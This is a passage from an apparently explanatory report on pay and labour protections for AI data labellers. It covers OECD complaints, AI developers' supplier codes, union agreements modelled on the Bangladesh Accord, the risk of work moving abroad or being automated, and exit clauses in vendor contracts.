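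The French National Contact Point accepted the case in June 2020 and offered mediation, according to its *Teleperformance in France and the World* (2021). In August UNI proposed a draft agreement, but Teleperformance later refused to continue direct talks, and mediation ended in November. The National Contact Point issued its final statement 15 months after the complaint, against a target of 12. It found that Teleperformance's pandemic measures broadly met the Guidelines, and recommended that the company do more to protect the right to organise. Two of the union organisations on the National Contact Point did not support the statement.

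UNI Global Union's *French OECD Contact Point calls on Teleperformance to strengthen due diligence* (2021) called the Contact Point's recommendations strong, but Teleperformance was free to ignore them. In December 2022, the company signed a global agreement with UNI on the right to organise and bargain. The complaint may have helped, but more immediate pressure came three weeks earlier, when news of a Colombian government investigation into the treatment of content moderators cut Teleperformance's share price by about a third in a day.

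A complaint against an American developer would probably achieve less. The US body offers mediation but has traditionally not decided whether a company broke the Guidelines. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, proposes stronger implementation in *The way forward for the OECD Guidelines for MNEs on RBC* (2026). Even under the present rules, a complaint costs little, does not require an employment contract and can make a developer answer questions about its vendors, but it will not recover $200 for the labeller in Case C.

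### What developers' supplier codes promise

Most large developers require suppliers to follow a published code. The OpenAI *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated in October, is unusually specific about labelling. Vendors must limit exposure to distressing material or rotate tasks where needed, describe psychologically unsafe work during recruitment, and let labellers decline it without retaliation or loss of pay they are legally owed.

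The code requires vendors to pay any legal minimum wage that applies, but not a living wage. The self-employed labeller in Case A may not be entitled to a minimum wage. The code's other pay rules can go beyond the law. Vendors must pay overtime at the legal rate or a recognised industry rate, whichever is higher, give equal pay for equal work and qualification, and never deduct wages as a punishment. The code limits the working week to 60 hours including overtime, except in emergencies, and requires a day off every seven days. It also forbids vendors from requiring unpaid work to meet performance targets. A labeller could argue that this rule covers compulsory training, but it less clearly covers unpaid waiting between tasks.

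The code is stronger on subcontracting. Vendors may not use subcontractors or platforms to avoid their obligations, must check that relevant subcontractors follow equivalent standards, and must name them if OpenAI asks. They must also keep records of workers hired through third parties. If OpenAI used these powers, it could probably identify the subcontractor in Case C.

Labellers can report problems directly to OpenAI, anonymously if they wish. The code names platform and remote workers among those who must have access to a reporting channel. But a labeller will not think of writing to OpenAI if her vendor refers to it only as "the client". OpenAI could solve this by requiring vendors to put the reporting address on every task page.

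Google requires suppliers to give each worker a written agreement on the nature of the work, wages and hours, in a language the worker understands. The labeller in Case C would benefit from this rule because she or he has only a spoken agreement. Amazon told Silva that its standards apply to all suppliers of goods and services and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Google and Amazon both set a normal limit of 60 hours a week. Amazon checks labelling vendors' security and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements before recommending them to its cloud customers, but Silva found no sign that it checks labour conditions. Scale AI, itself a vendor, has a *Business Partners Code of Conduct* that requires safe conditions from the companies that work for it.

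In each case, the developer or someone it authorises checks compliance. OpenAI can request documents, send auditors and act against a vendor that repeatedly breaks the rules, but it does not promise to publish the results. It can also change the code at any time. In the code, OpenAI makes no promises about its own conduct as a buyer, such as paying vendors enough to comply or giving notice before a project ends.

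Employees of Walmart's suppliers in five countries sued the company, arguing that a similar code obliged it to protect them. In 2009 a US federal appeals court, applying California law, ruled against them because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect factories but had not promised to do so. A labeller suing a California developer would face the same problem unless the developer's code contained a clear promise to her.

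Developers also have a legal reason to promise little to their suppliers' workers. Google used to require American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. It dropped these rules in 2024, reportedly to avoid being treated as a joint employer that had to bargain with suppliers' staff. Governments could reduce this risk by stating that setting a minimum standard does not in itself make a buyer an employer.

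### What unions have asked for since 2025

In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi, with UNI's support. They asked technology companies for limits on exposure to traumatic content, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, and counselling that continues for at least two years after a worker leaves. These demands would also suit labellers, many of whom see the same kinds of images.

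The human rights group Equidem wants the companies at the top of the supply chain to share legal responsibility. It interviewed 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), a wider brief based on interviews with more than 200 data workers and delivery riders, makes the same demand. In January 2026, staff of the vendor Covalen in Dublin, some of whom train AI for Meta, went on strike for union recognition, higher pay, and better leave and redundancy terms. In November, TUAC pressed governments at the OECD for stronger labour rights across the AI supply chain.

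Organising is difficult when labellers are in different countries and can suddenly lose their accounts. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative that aims to connect labellers across borders and support them in disputes. Competition law is another obstacle, because independent contractors who agree on a common price may break US antitrust law. EU guidelines of 2022 allow many self-employed people without staff to bargain collectively, but they do not protect a labeller in Manila from US law.

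### How a union can enforce an agreement

UNI's agreement with Teleperformance could help office employees like the woman in Case B. It would be of little use in Cases A and C, because platforms and small subcontractors have not signed it. Teleperformance's clients have not signed it either, so an AI developer can still demand a price too low to fund a raise.

The clothing industry has a stronger model. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global unions. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results. The brands had to make repairs affordable for their suppliers and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and in 2018 one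 brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories.

A similar agreement for labelling would need the AI developer's signature and precise promises. An arbitrator could apply "the local living wage for all time at the platform's disposal", but "fair pay" is too vague. The union would need access to task records and a list of subcontractors. The agreement should give arbitrators the power to order payment. Courts in the United States, India, Kenya and the Philippines generally enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, but some countries limit this to commercial disputes, so the agreement should state that disputes under it are commercial.

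In Case C, the union could use such an agreement to claim the missing $200 from the developer without first proving who employed the labeller. The main difficulty is getting developers to sign. The brands signed after a disaster that shocked their customers, whereas harm to labellers is spread over many homes and offices. Strikes by specialists whom a developer cannot quickly replace might give unions more bargaining power.

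### Whether higher standards drive the work away

The main objection to enforceable standards is that buyers will move the work to a cheaper country or automate it. Labellers have reason to take this seriously. Labellers on Google's Appen project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, and Google ended the contract the following year. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 direct employees. After moderators sued Meta in Kenya, some of its African moderation work moved to Ghana, where moderators were preparing their own claims by 2025.

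The timing alone does not prove that the raise or the lawsuits caused these moves. Google cited efficiency, and buyers also leave places where standards are low. Scale AI, for example, closed Remotasks to Kenyan workers in March 2024, although those workers had few rights to enforce. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama failed to persuade its client to stay. But governments behave as though labour rights drive investors away, and Silva describes a "race to the bottom" in Kenya.

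The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment by the economist John Horton on an online marketplace for freelance work. The site randomly assigned some employers a minimum hourly wage when they posted a job. Hiring fell only slightly, but employers bought considerably fewer hours, partly because they chose more productive workers. A minimum wage for labellers might therefore raise pay for experienced workers and make it harder for beginners to find work. The minimum applied wherever the worker lived, so the experiment does not measure how much work would move if only one country raised its wages.

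Research on clothing is a little more encouraging. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s anti-sweatshop campaigns against brands such as Nike. Wages rose strongly at the targeted factories. Profits fell and some smaller plants closed, but the researchers found no significant loss of employment overall. However, factories are harder to move than labelling projects.

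The possible saving from moving can be estimated for the earlier order of 100,000 rankings. If each takes four minutes:

hours needed = 100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,667

cost of paying $3 an hour instead of $2 ≈ $6,667

This adds less than seven cents to each ranking. For a single order, training a new team and correcting its early mistakes could cost as much as moving the work would save. A developer that places hundreds of similar orders a year has more to gain from moving, especially if the work doesn't require a language that few labellers know.

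### Replacing labellers with machines

Low wages do little to protect labellers from automation. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT could annotate text for less than a third of a cent per item, about 30 times more cheaply than workers on Mechanical Turk. A labeller who earns six cents a task costs about 20 times as much as ChatGPT, and would still cost about ten times as much if her pay were halved.

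Developers therefore already have a strong reason to automate any task a model can do well enough. They still pay people where human judgement, specialist knowledge or an independent check on the model is worth the price. In September 2025 the AI developer xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists. Higher pay could still speed up automation where the choice between a person and a model is close, for example when a person must correct most of the model's labels.

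### Standards that survive a move

Common international standards reduce the advantage a platform gains by moving to another country, but do not remove it. If Kenya and Ghana both ratified Convention 193 and required platforms to pay for waiting time, a platform could not avoid that rule by moving from one to the other. It could still save money by moving to Ghana if the minimum wage there were lower.

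Duties on buyers are harder to avoid because they do not depend on where the labellers live. Under the EU Directive, Google would owe the same due diligence for labellers in Accra as for those in Nairobi. OpenAI's code also applies to suppliers everywhere. A living wage requirement would vary with local prices, so poorer countries could still compete on cost, but not by paying less than people need to live on.

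Neither approach helps much when the work ends. Under the EU Directive, a buyer that wants to suspend a supplier over serious harm must first consider whether suspension would do more damage, then give reasonable notice and reduce the harm the suspension causes. These rules do not cover a developer that leaves because it has found a cheaper vendor or no longer needs the labels.

National law may not fill this gap. Capital FM reports that Sama issued its redundancy notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires at least 15 days' severance pay for each completed year of service. A labeller in Case B who loses her job during her first five-month contract would get no severance pay.

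Developers could accept an exit clause in their vendor contracts, which might require two months' notice, payment for all completed work, and a contribution to severance pay for people on short contracts. One month's pay for each of the 1,108 Sama workers, at the lowest monthly salary Fairwork recorded there, would be about 34 million shillings, or $265,000. The Accord went further, requiring brands to maintain their orders from the larger Bangladeshi factories for two years as long as this remained commercially viable. In labelling, such a clause would be more reliable if a union also signed it, because a vendor that hopes for another order may not want to take its client to arbitration.
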